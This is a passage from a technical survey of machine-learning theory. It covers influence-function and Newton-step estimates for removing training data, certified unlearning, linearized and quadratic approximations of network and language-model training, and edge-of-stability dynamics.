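Curvature partly explains why influence underestimates the effect of removing examples. In a convex model, removing examples can only reduce curvature, so the inverse Hessian grows. Koh and colleagues prove that influence therefore underestimates the increase in loss on the removed examples, apart from higher-order terms. This guarantee does not extend to predictions on new inputs. On synthetic data, they built groups of examples for which the influence and Newton estimates have opposite signs, and others for which the two estimates rank the groups differently.

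The good rankings are therefore a property of the datasets that the theory doesn't explain. For groups that arose naturally, the rank correlation was 1 when each group consisted of the examples labelled by one automatic rule, and between 0.77 and 0.86 when each consisted of the sentence pairs written by one crowdworker.

### How the errors scale

The classical result treats the number of parameters as fixed. Removing $k$ of $n$ examples typically has an effect of order $k/n$. *When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) adapts earlier proofs to show that the influence error is at most a constant times $(k/n)^2$, so the relative error shrinks as the fraction removed gets smaller. But the constant can be very large, because it depends on the largest value of the inverse Hessian over a region containing all the retrained models.

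In logistic regression, for example, no positive lower bound on the curvature holds for all weights. An example that the model assigns probability $p$ adds curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which falls exponentially as the weights grow and the predictions approach certainty. A regularization penalty of strength $\lambda$ provides such a bound, but the resulting error bounds grow as $1/\lambda^3$, so they are large at the small values of $\lambda$ that work well.

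*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) replaces this global condition with a local one. The argument has three steps.

1. The Newton step would bring the gradient of the remaining loss to zero if the Hessian stayed constant. Because it changes along the way, some gradient is left over, of size at most $c$.
2. Suppose the remaining loss has curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction within a distance $r$ of the Newton estimate. Moving a distance $s$ away from the estimate then adds at least $\mu s$ to the slope in that direction.
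3. Beyond the distance $c/\mu$ this added slope outweighs the leftover gradient, so the loss rises. If $c/\mu<r$, the remaining loss must have a local minimum within $c/\mu$ of the Newton estimate.

In a convex model, that minimum is the retrained model. All the conditions concern the neighbourhood of the Newton step, so one can check them without knowing where retraining would end.

The theorem gives explicit rates for logistic regression without regularization, on features drawn from a normal distribution. The rates below leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and they are tight, meaning the errors really are this large.

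| Removed examples | Error of the Newton step | Gap between influence and Newton estimates |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ at random | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^{1.5}d^{0.5}+k^{0.5}d^{1.5})/n^2$ |
| Worst choice of $k$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{0.5}d^{1.5})/n^2$ |

For random removals, the gap is $\sqrt{d/k}+\sqrt{k/d}$ times the Newton error. With $k=10$ and $d=10{,}000$, the influence estimate is about 32 times as far from the retrained model as the Newton estimate, up to the omitted factors. The proof requires $n$ to be much larger than both $k^2$ and $d^2$, which here means far above $10^8$.

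With that much data, both estimates are very accurate. The Newton step has length about $\sqrt{kd}/n$, so the relative error of influence is about $(k+d)/n$. For $n=10^{10}$ that is one part in a million, and a 32-fold improvement would matter in few applications. The difference becomes important when $d$ is a sizeable fraction of $n$, where the rates are only conjectured to hold for random removals. Some evidence for the conjecture comes from a simulation with 65,536 examples and 512 dimensions, where $d^2$ was four times $n$. The Newton step was still substantially more accurate than influence, especially for large removals.

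In $(k+d)/n$, the $d/n$ term is the average leverage, which the rescaled influence function corrects for. The $k/n$ term arises because removing $k$ random examples shrinks the whole Hessian by about that fraction. Multiplying the rescaled estimate by $n/(n-k)$ corrects for this too, and Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the result is about as accurate as the Newton step for both random and worst-case removals. For worst-case removals with $k$ larger than $d$, the $k^2$ term dominates both columns of the table, and the theorem no longer shows an advantage for the Newton step over plain influence.

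### Certified removal

An accurate estimate of the retrained weights can still reveal the deleted data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a regression in which each training example has a feature that no other example has. Retraining without an example leaves the weight on its feature at exactly zero, so even a tiny nonzero weight shows that the model was once trained on that example.

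Certified removal methods make training random and compare the probabilities of the resulting models. Removal is certified at level $\varepsilon$ if, for every set of possible models, the probability that removal produces a model in the set is within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of the probability that retraining does. A weaker version also lets the probabilities differ by a small additional amount $\delta$. The procedure below applies to linear models with a convex loss and a regularization penalty.

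1. Before training, draw a random vector $b$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, and add the term $b^\top\theta$ to the loss.
2. When a deletion request arrives, take a Newton step using the Hessian of the remaining data.
3. Compute an upper bound on the gradient that is left over at the new weights. This gradient would be zero at the exact retrained model.
4. Add the bound to a running total. If the total exceeds $\sigma\varepsilon/c$, with $c=\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$, retrain from scratch with a new $b$.

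The random term masks a leftover gradient $u$ because weights that leave a gradient $u$ under the vector $b$ are the exact optimum under $b-u$. If $u$ is small compared with the spread of $b$, someone who sees the weights but not $b$ cannot distinguish an imperfect removal from a perfect retraining with slightly different noise. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$, the total leftover gradient may reach about $0.23\,\sigma$. In least squares the leftover gradient is exactly zero, so deletions need no noise and add nothing to this total.

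In other models, each deletion uses up part of the budget. The Newton step accounts for the deleted example's gradient but not for the error left by earlier deletions, so the errors accumulate. The worst-case bound grows linearly with the number of deletions made one at a time, but roughly as $m^2$ for a batch of $m$ deletions, because the whole batch uses a single Hessian.

More noise or a stronger penalty allows more deletions but lowers accuracy. On a scene-classification task with a million images, Guo and colleagues supported over 10,000 deletions, but accuracy fell from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. Removing unusual examples, such as oddly shaped 3s and 8s among handwritten digits, required the largest weight changes.

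Guo and colleagues' bound on the leftover gradient, computed from the data, is several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound, but the true leftover gradient is much smaller still. The procedure therefore uses up its error budget and requires retraining long before the guarantee is at risk.

Noise also limits how much data the method can remove before retraining becomes better. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) compares guarantees for the loss on new data after up to $k$ deletions. Retraining has an excess loss of order $1/n+(k/n)^2$, and a Newton step with noise adds $d^2k^4/(\varepsilon^2n^4)$. The added term is smaller than retraining's $(k/n)^2$ term only if $dk/n<\varepsilon$. With 10,000 parameters and $\varepsilon=1$, fewer than one example in 10,000 can be deleted before the added term is larger, ignoring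 constants.

### More than one Newton step

Further Newton steps reduce the error quickly. According to *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026), the bound after $K$ steps is of order $(k/n)^{2^K}$, up to logarithmic factors. If 1 per cent of the data is removed, this factor is about $10^{-4}$ after one step and $10^{-8}$ after two.

Extra steps can also remove the need for a running budget. In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) compute the gradient of all the remaining data before every step, so each step also corrects errors from earlier deletions. They study regularized models, such as logistic regression, with about as many parameters as examples. With high probability, a few steps per deletion keep the error small while any fixed fraction of the data is deleted one example at a time.

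The number of steps depends on the guarantee. If the operator may keep a private, noise-free copy of the model, one step is enough to make each published model safe by itself. Protecting against someone who compares all the published models takes two steps and more noise, in proportion to the square root of the number of releases. If the operator may keep only the noisy published model, the first guarantee takes two steps and the second takes three.

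Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, had found a single step unreliable in the same regime, even for one deletion, because the noise needed to hide its error also made the predictions inaccurate. The results probably differ because of the type of noise. Zou and colleagues used Laplace noise, whose typical length grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while Shang and colleagues used Gaussian noise, whose typical length grows only as the square root of that number, under a guarantee that allows a small $\delta$.

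### What fails in deep networks

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the training objective has a unique optimum, that training reaches it, and that the Hessian there is invertible. Deep networks generally violate all three assumptions.

The three-weight network with target 8 has no unique optimum. It fits perfectly at $(2,2,2)$, at $(1,2,4)$ and at infinitely many other points, so the data weights do not determine $\hat\theta$. Under squared error, its Hessian at $(2,2,2)$ has eigenvalues 48, 0 and 0, so it has no inverse. In larger networks some eigenvalues may also be negative, and a Newton step then moves towards higher loss along those directions. The usual remedy is damping, which *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as making the loss locally convex. Where the curvature is small compared with the damping constant,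 the estimated weight change is roughly the gradient divided by that constant, so its size depends on the constant chosen.

Stopping training early causes another error. If the full training loss still has a gradient $r$ when training ends, the remaining data has gradient $r-g_T$, and the Newton step contains an extra term, $-H_{-T}^{-1}r$, which continues training rather than removing the influence of the deleted examples. The influence formula omits $r$, but it is the derivative of the final parameters only if the gradient there is zero.

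For non-convex losses, Rubinstein and Hopkins's local theorem shows only that some local minimum lies near the Newton estimate, and retraining from new random weights may reach a different one. Guo and colleagues listed non-convex losses as unsupported in 2019, and the survey *SoK* (2026) still gives non-convexity as a main reason why certificates for convex models scale poorly to deep networks. Retraining experiments are needed to measure how large the errors are in practice.

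The guarantees do hold if only the last layer is trained on the data that may have to be deleted. With the earlier layers fixed, training a regularized linear classifier on their outputs is a convex problem with an invertible Hessian and a single optimum, which standard solvers reach. Guo and colleagues did this for the scene images, using features from a network trained on public data.

If the features are also learned from private data, the network that computes them needs its own guarantee. Guo and colleagues trained this network with differential privacy, which adds enough noise during training to hide any single example, and proved that the total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the $\varepsilon$ for the features and the $\varepsilon$ for the last layer. On photographs of house numbers, with a total $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1, this method reached 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 22.7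 per cent for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. Last-layer removal cannot certify the deletion of pretraining text from an ordinary language model, because training on that text changed every layer.

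## Training the approximation in place of the network during pretraining

Researchers can test an expansion by training it from a saved checkpoint and comparing the result with ordinary training. The test requires no Lipschitz constant or assumption about width. Repeating it at many checkpoints shows when in training the expansion works.

Researchers can score either the outputs of the trained linearized model or those of the real network with the trained weights put back into it. As the three-weight network showed, a linearized model can learn a task perfectly while its weights are useless in the real network.

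### Image classifiers

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a 20-layer network to sort small photographs into 10 or 100 classes. At various points in training, they linearized the network and trained the linearized model for another 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The model linearized at the random initial weights did poorly. Three or four epochs of ordinary training before linearizing cut the linearized model's error by at least a factor of three. After 30 to 90 epochs, the linearized model did about as well as a network trained normally for all 200.

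The kernel changed rapidly during the first few epochs, then slowly and steadily. Linearizing too early therefore freezes the kernel before it has adapted to the data.

These results use the linearized model's own outputs. Fort and colleagues also trained a linearized version of a wider network and put the trained weights back into the real network, whose accuracy did not improve at all. The kernel was good enough to learn the task, but training the expansion did not produce weights that worked in the real network.

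*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) studied how the kernel $K$ changes during training. It defines the kernel's alignment with labels $y(x)=\pm1$ as the average of $y(x)\,K(x,x')\,y(x')$ over pairs of inputs. The alignment is high when training on one input moves the output toward the correct label on others. Alignment grew much more with the labels the network was learning than with other functions.

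They also found that many tasks had the same order of difficulty for models linearized at initialization as for the real networks, even where the accuracies differed widely. On ordinary photographs, the real networks did better mostly when the training set was large, which required the weights to move further. On artificial labels built from the initial kernel's eigenfunctions, the linearized models did better than the real networks. High accuracy in a linearized model is therefore weak evidence that the real network behaves linearly.

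The kernel may also keep improving for much longer than a few epochs. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) found steady improvement through most of training in some image tasks. On one task, telling dogs from horses, the real network's error fell with the number of training examples $n$ as $n^{-0.307}$, compared with $n^{-0.185}$ for the model linearized at initialization. Ten times as much data would therefore halve the network's error but reduce the linearized model's by only about a third. Lowering the learning rate tenfold changed the network's scaling to $n^{-0.262}$, which closed only part of the gap.

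### A language model expanded at every tenth of training

Meterez and colleagues ran the test on language-model pretraining. They trained a transformer with 150 million parameters, not counting the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back, on 3 billion tokens of web text. They did separate runs with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, and tuned the learning rate for each batch size. The learning rate rose during the first tenth of training and then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak.

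They saved a checkpoint after every tenth of training and continued training from each one for another tenth of the token budget, once with the linearized network under cross-entropy and once with the quadratic loss built from the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. Everything else matched the original run, including the learning-rate schedule and Adam's internal state. They then put a running average of the resulting weights into the real network and measured its loss on held-out text.

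The approximation counts as valid at time $t$ if

$$\left|\frac{\hat L_t-L_t}{L_{\text{ref}}-L_t}\right|\le 0.1,$$

where $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss at the checkpoint, $L_t$ is the loss after ordinary training, and $\hat L_t$ is the real network's loss at the weights that came from training the approximation. If ordinary training lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.90, for example, the approximation has to give a loss between 2.89 and 2.91. The table shows how long each approximation stayed valid, as a percentage of the full token budget. Each continuation covered 10 per cent of the budget, so 10 is the highest possible value.

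| Batch size | Approximation | From 10% | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% | From 90% | From 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearized network | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Linearized network | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| 64 | Quadratic loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearized network | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
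| 1,024 | Quadratic loss | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

Both approximations failed almost immediately from the 10 per cent checkpoint. From the midpoint, the linearized network stayed valid for 1 to 2.3 per cent of the training budget, or about 30 to 70 million tokens. From the 90 per cent checkpoint, it stayed valid for the whole continuation at every batch size, so its true limit there could be longer than 10 per cent of the budget.

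The number of weight updates does not explain these differences. At the midpoint, the linearized network was valid for about 29,000 updates with a batch size of 1, but only about 66 with a batch size of 1,024.

The quadratic loss did worse than cross-entropy over most of training. Both approximations linearize the network in the same way, so the difference must come from the loss. The curvature of cross-entropy with respect to a token's score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This curvature falls from 0.25 to 0.09 as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but the quadratic loss keeps the value from the checkpoint. This may account for part of the gap, although Meterez and colleagues do not establish the cause.

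The criterion compares only average losses, so even a value of 10 in the table does not show that the approximation predicts individual outputs, as influence functions must. The experiment also covers only one architecture, one optimizer and one model size, which is small by current standards.

### Leaving out negative curvature

The quadratic model behaves very differently with $G$ than with the full Hessian $H$. Suppose $H$ has an eigenvalue $-\lambda$, with $\lambda>0$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on the full quadratic expansion multiplies the distance from the stationary point along the corresponding eigenvector by $1+\eta\lambda$ at every step. A smaller learning rate slows this growth but cannot stop it. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports negative curvature throughout pretraining in language models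 of up to 787 million parameters. The full quadratic expansion diverged while real training stayed stable.

Meterez and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues of both matrices at 10, 50 and 100 per cent of training. A Hessian for 150 million parameters is too large to store, but a computer can multiply it by a vector without storing it. For each estimate, they did 1,200 of these multiplications in succession, using 10 million tokens of text. This method, Lanczos quadrature, let them estimate eigenvalues down to roughly a millionth of the largest.

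The largest eigenvalues of $G$ and $H$ were similar. Among the smaller ones, the $i$-th eigenvalue fell roughly as $i^{-0.96}$ for $G$ and $i^{-0.65}$ for $H$, with little dependence on batch size. At batch sizes of 1 and 64, there was also a distinct group of large eigenvalues, about as many as the tokens in the vocabulary. Their eigenvectors lay mostly in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token.

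The two matrices differed much more after rescaling for Adam. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so its stability depends on the Hessian with each weight's row divided by the same estimate. In this rescaled Hessian, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at batch size 64 and much larger at 1,024. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the first weight matrix of the feed-forward blocks. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is units that hardly ever activate. The gradients for such a unit's weights are nearly always zero, so Adam's estimate of their size shrinks, and dividing by it inflates the curvature.

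Cai and colleagues also rescaled the Hessian for Adam, but found that after warm-up the negative eigenvalues were less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. They used weight decay and a different averaging period for Adam's estimates, which may explain the disagreement.

At batch size 1,024, the quadratic loss leaves out this very large negative curvature but still predicts the average loss from 90 per cent onward. Perhaps training hardly moves along the directions with negative curvature, or higher-order terms in the real network counteract it. The loss comparison does not show which explanation is correct. The comparison supports the quadratic loss built from the linearized network, which differs from the second-order expansion of the true loss.

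### Restarting from new expansions

Repeated expansion can also serve as a training method. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* first briefly trains a model with 150 million parameters in the ordinary way. It then repeatedly expands the network, trains the expansion on a large batch of text with a standard optimizer, and updates the real weights.

In a run of 3 billion tokens with batches of 120 million tokens, about 20 expansions brought the loss to 3.45. A standard version of Adam reached 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million tokens, or about 2,500 updates. With 120-million-token batches, it made only about 20 updates and ended above 4.4.

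Each expansion covered about 4 per cent of the training budget, far more than the valid stretches Meterez and colleagues found in the first half of training. The results are compatible because an expansion can lead to much better weights without reproducing the loss curve of ordinary training, and the next expansion can correct some of its errors.

The quadratic loss did almost as well here as the linearized network with cross-entropy, but it needed a line search to train stably. After training each quadratic expansion, the method tried different step lengths from the old weights towards the new ones and kept the one with the lowest true loss. Training with cross-entropy did not require this step. This may be because the quadratic loss often gives a useful direction but moves the weights too far along it. Meterez and colleagues made no such correction, so any overshoot would count fully against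 the quadratic loss in their test.

### Late training or a low learning rate?

In the table, the approximations work best late in training, when the learning rate is also low. Under the cosine schedule, the learning rate is about 63 per cent of its peak at the midpoint and 13 per cent at the 90 per cent checkpoint. If the displacement over a fixed number of updates shrinks in proportion, it is about eight times smaller at the 90 per cent checkpoint than at the peak learning rate. The remainder bound grows with the square of the displacement, so it would be about sixty times smaller even if the Jacobian changed as quickly with the weights as before.

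Meterez and colleagues also ran the experiment with a learning rate that stayed constant after warm-up, and averaged the weights instead of lowering the rate. The approximations tracked these runs very poorly, and the quadratic ones were much less stable than under the cosine schedule. Being late in training is therefore not enough to make the approximation accurate. However, the comparison does not completely isolate step size, because the constant-rate runs also reach different weights.

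Lower curvature probably doesn't explain the late agreement. In the cosine runs, curvature began to grow again as the learning rate fell. The overall distribution of eigenvalues also changed little between 50 and 100 per cent of training, while the stretch over which the linearized network stayed valid at batch size 1 grew from 1 to 10 per cent of the budget. The landscape could still have become easier to approximate if its curvature changed more slowly along the path, since a quadratic model's accuracy depends on that rate of change. Eigenvalues from separate checkpoints don't measure it.

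The image experiments suggest that a low learning rate is not enough either to make the linearized network train as well as the real one. Fort and colleagues took checkpoints from a run with a learning rate of 0.1, then continued training both the real network and its linearized version at 0.001. From checkpoints in the first few epochs, the real network still reached a lower error. From later checkpoints, the difference disappeared. In another run with a constant learning rate, the kernel still changed quickly at first and slowly afterwards, so the slowdown did not depend on lowering the rate.

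For these image classifiers, linearized training matched real training only after the early changes in the kernel and at a low learning rate. The late agreement in language models may have the same two causes. To test this, one could take checkpoints from a language model trained at a constant learning rate, then train both the real network and its expansion from each checkpoint at a low rate.

Noise from the random differences between batches may also matter. It tends to push training towards regions of lower curvature, which a quadratic model cannot reproduce because its curvature is fixed. Meterez and colleagues take the agreement late in training as a sign that this effect is weak by then. They suspect that runs with a constant learning rate are hard to approximate because these runs stay at the edge of stability, where a slightly higher learning rate would make training on the quadratic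 model diverge. Cai and colleagues found that a large enough cut in the learning rate moves training away from this edge.

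## Why a quadratic loss mispredicts the optimizer

Gradient descent on a fixed quadratic diverges above a certain learning rate, and the edge of stability comes from this property. A real network can keep learning above that rate because the curvature of its loss changes as the weights move.

### The stability limit

The quadratic loss $\tfrac12 a x^2$, with a single weight $x$ and curvature $a>0$, has gradient $ax$, so a gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $x$ with $(1-\eta a)x$. This factor lies between $-1$ and $1$ when $a$ is below $2/\eta$, so $x$ shrinks towards the minimum. When $a$ is above $2/\eta$, each step jumps across the minimum and leaves $x$ further from it than before.

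With several weights, gradient descent acts along each eigenvector of the Hessian as it would on a single weight, so the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with eigenvalues 20 and 1. A learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the error in the sharp direction by $-0.8$ at each step, and training converges. A rate of 0.11 multiplies it by $-1.2$, so the error grows about 9,000-fold in 50 steps. Standard momentum with parameter $\beta$ raises the maximum stable sharpness at learning rate $\eta$ to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, or $3.8/\eta$ at the common setting of $\beta = 0.9$.

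The same limit shows how much a first-order estimate of the loss can miss. A gradient step has displacement $-\eta g$, so the second-order expansion predicts a change in loss of

$$-\eta\|g\|^2+\tfrac12\eta^2\,g^{\top}Hg .$$

If $S$ is the sharpness, $g^{\top}Hg$ is at most $S\|g\|^2$, so the second-order term is at most $\eta S/2$ times the size of the first-order term. At $S=2/\eta$, the two terms are equal in size if the gradient points exactly along the sharpest direction. The first-order term then predicts a decrease, but the quadratic predicts no change because the step lands at the same height on the other side of the valley. If only half of the squared gradient norm lies in that direction and the rest in flat directions, the second-order term cancels half of the predicted decrease.

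### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers on the whole training set at every step, which removes the noise from random batches. While the sharpness was below $2/\eta$, it nearly always rose. Once it reached $2/\eta$, it hovered there or slightly above. The loss then went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability.

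In one small network, the learning rate was 0.01, so the limit on the sharpness was 200. When the sharpness crossed that limit, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the oscillations grew as the quadratic predicts. After about 215 steps the loss spiked. Training on the quadratic would have diverged, but the real loss soon started to fall again.

In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate by a third after training had reached the edge of stability. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit. When they trained a larger convolutional network with nearly infinitesimal steps, which effectively removed the limit, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, sharpness also dropped at the end of training, when confident predictions flatten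 the loss. Cohen and colleagues did not know why sharpening occurs.

Training can also start with the sharpness above the limit. In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) credit Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020) with explaining this case, known as a catapult, in which a large learning rate lets training escape from a sharp starting point. The loss spikes once and then recovers. At the edge of stability, the sharpness keeps rising back to the limit, so smaller instabilities of the same kind can occur repeatedly.

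The three-weight network with target 8 shows why a learning rate can rule out some solutions. The network fits the target perfectly at $(2,2,2)$, where the sharpness is 48, and at $(1,2,4)$, where it is 84. With a learning rate of 0.03, gradient descent is stable only where the sharpness is below about 67. It can settle at the first solution, but a small deviation from the second along its sharpest direction grows by about half at each step.

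### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

The quadratic expansion omits third derivatives, which describe how curvature changes as the weights move. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) derives their effect and credits Damian and colleagues with identifying the mechanism, called self-stabilization. Suppose successive weights alternate between $\bar w+xu$ and $\bar w-xu$, where $\bar w$ is the centre of the oscillation, $u$ is the sharpest direction and $x$ is the size of the swing.

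1. When the sharpness is above $2/\eta$, each step makes $x$ larger.
2. Over two steps, the centre moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends. The parts proportional to $x$ have opposite signs and cancel.
3. The part proportional to $x^2$ has the same sign at both ends and remains. The average gradient is approximately $\nabla L(\bar w)+\tfrac{x^2}{2}\nabla S(\bar w)$, so descent now also lowers the sharpness, and does so more strongly as the swing grows.
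4. Once the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, the swing shrinks and the extra term fades. Ordinary training then raises the sharpness again.

*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) gives an example that can be simplified to the loss $\tfrac12 yx^2-\varepsilon y$, here with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.3. At $x=0$ the sharpness is $y$, and the stability limit is about 6.67. Each step multiplies $x$ by $1-0.3y$ and changes $y$ by $0.3(\varepsilon-\tfrac12x^2)$. While $x$ is tiny, $y$ rises by 0.003 per step. At $y=7$, $x$ changes sign and grows in size by 10 per cent each step. Once $x$ exceeds about 0.14 in size, $y$ starts to fall, and it eventually drops below the limit.

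The quadratic expansion at $x=0$, $y=7$ is $\tfrac72x^2-\varepsilon y$. Its curvature stays at 7 however large $x$ becomes, so $x$ diverges. Berthier's full example has two more terms. One gradually damps the cycles of rising and falling sharpness, as happens in real networks, and the other keeps $x$ from staying at exactly zero.

### Smooth models of an oscillating path

Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, has no oscillation and therefore no limit on sharpness. In 2024 Cohen, Damian and colleagues introduced the central flow to fix this. As Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, describe it, the central flow follows the average position of the weights. With one unstable direction, that position moves along

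$$-\eta\left[\nabla L(\bar w)+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla S(\bar w)\right],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared swing. Below the limit, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. At the limit, $\sigma^2$ takes whatever value stops the sharpness from rising further. Setting the rate of change of $S$ to zero gives

$$\sigma^2=-\frac{2\,\nabla S^{\top}\nabla L}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

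In the simplified example this is $2\varepsilon$, which corresponds to a typical swing of 0.14, exactly the size at which $y$ stops rising. According to Berthier, the central flow matched the averaged path very well in experiments on many datasets and architectures. It does not reproduce the spikes and fluctuations around that path, because it averages them out.

In a 2026 paper, Regis and Chewi introduced the rod flow, which treats two successive weight vectors as the ends of a rod and gives separate equations for the rod's midpoint and extent. It recovers the $2/\eta$ limit and was about as accurate as the central flow on representative networks. Marion points out that it missed self-stabilization when training first reached the edge of stability. Regis and Chewi's later paper, from the same year, corrects an error in the original equations so that the rod flow tracks this transition too.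 It also extends both flows to Adam.

Marion's edge flow has equations for the centre, direction and size of the swing. The swing grows at rate $S-2/\eta$, where $S$ is the sharpness and $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the sharpness can overshoot $2/\eta$ before the cubic term reduces it. In a small vision transformer, the edge flow reproduced the loss spikes and the damped fluctuations in sharpness at the onset. Simulating one training step takes at least about three times as much computation as the step itself.

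Berthier derives the central flow as a limit of gradient descent on a loss with a steep valley and a slope along its floor that is smaller by a factor $\varepsilon$. The weights oscillate from one step to the next, the sharpness fluctuates over about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ steps, and the centre drifts along the valley over about $1/\varepsilon$ steps (100 and 10,000 steps for $\varepsilon=0.0001$). This drift follows the central flow as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The derivation is formal, meaning that it matches terms of the same order without bounding the rest. It also assumes that the path stays within the stable part of the valley, and Berthier notes artificial examples where it doesn't.

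### Noise lowers the limit

Language models train on random batches, and the curvature differs from one batch to the next. Suppose a single weight has average curvature $h$, and the curvature of a batch of $B$ examples varies around it with variance $v/B$. If the noise in curvature is independent from step to step, each step multiplies the average squared error by

$$(1-\eta h)^2+\eta^2\frac{v}{B},$$

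apart from an additive noise term. The error stays bounded if

$$\eta<\frac{2h}{h^2+v/B}.$$

For large batches, the stability condition reduces to the usual $\eta<2/h$, and changing the batch size has little effect on it. For small batches, it becomes approximately $\eta/B<2h/v$, so halving the batch size is as destabilizing as doubling the learning rate. With $h=1$ and $v=100$, the highest stable learning rate is 0.020 for a batch size of 1, 0.039 for 2 and 1.98 for 10,000.

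Meterez and colleagues use this difference to find out which limit applies. They took checkpoints of their 150-million-parameter language model at 10, 50 and 100 per cent of training and built the quadratic loss from the Gauss-Newton matrix. They then froze Adam's scaling of the weights and trained on this quadratic loss, multiplying the learning rate and the batch size by factors between ¼ and 4 (single-sequence batches could only be made larger). They ran each combination with ten random orderings of the data, stopping after a tenth of the training budget or when the loss reached 100.

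For training batches of 1 and 64 sequences, stability depended on both the learning rate and the batch size, and raising the two together did not change whether a run was stable. For batches of 1,024, stability depended on the learning rate alone. So noise set the limit at small batch sizes, and average curvature set it at large ones. Training on the quadratic was sometimes unstable at the original settings, but halving the learning rate always made it stable. In separate runs with a constant learning rate, training with batches of 1,024 was close to both limits.

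Training can be stable in a typical run but unstable on average. Meterez and colleagues give an example in which each step multiplies the error by either 0 or $-2$, with equal probability. The average squared error doubles at every step, but any single run almost certainly reaches zero soon. Some of their language-model results also suggest that typical runs can be stable when the average is not. In these cases, halving both the learning rate and the batch size made a stable setting unstable, which the theory for averages rules out.

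### A disagreement about small batches

With batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, Cai and colleagues found that the highest learning rate at which the quadratic remained stable was close to the actual rate for much of training. With batches of 256, it was close only early on, and from step 3,600 none of the higher rates they tried made the quadratic diverge. They tested over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. An earlier abstract of theirs reports the same pattern for models of up to 1.7 billion.

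Across five datasets, the batch size at which training reached the edge correlated strongly with the largest batch size that still gave a nearly optimal final loss. After a cut to 0.3 times the previous learning rate, 35 of 41 later checkpoints stayed stable at every rate tested. After smaller cuts from a high rate, training often returned to the edge.

The two groups tested stability in different ways:

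| | Meterez and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they varied | Learning rate and batch size | Learning rate only |
| Length of each test | Up to 10% of the token budget | 25 or 50 steps |
| Removal of negative curvature | Gauss-Newton matrix | Full Hessian plus a penalty |
| Sign of divergence | Loss of 100 | Displacement of 100,000 |

Meterez and colleagues think the length of the tests explains much of the disagreement. Fifty steps with batches of 256 sequences cover about 13 million tokens, compared with 300 million in their own longest tests. A slow instability could easily go unnoticed in so few steps. A displacement that starts at 1 and grows by 1 per cent per step takes almost 1,200 steps to reach 100,000.

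The range of learning rates could also matter. Cai and colleagues raised the rate by at most 40 per cent in their experiments across model sizes, so they would miss a limit at twice the training rate. They also removed all sequences containing rare tokens, about 6 per cent of the test data, which may have reduced the noise that destabilizes training with small batches. Meterez and colleagues removed only the most extreme 1 per cent. The penalty is a less likely explanation because it adds curvature in every direction, which should make divergence easier to trigger.

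Varying the learning rate alone cannot identify the cause of an instability, because a higher rate brings training closer to both limits. But it would still reveal a noise-driven limit if the test ran long enough at high enough rates. Neither group has run the other's test on the same checkpoints, so Meterez and colleagues' explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Their smaller batches, of 1 and 64 sequences, are also well below the batch size of 256 at which Cai and colleagues report the clearest absence of an edge.

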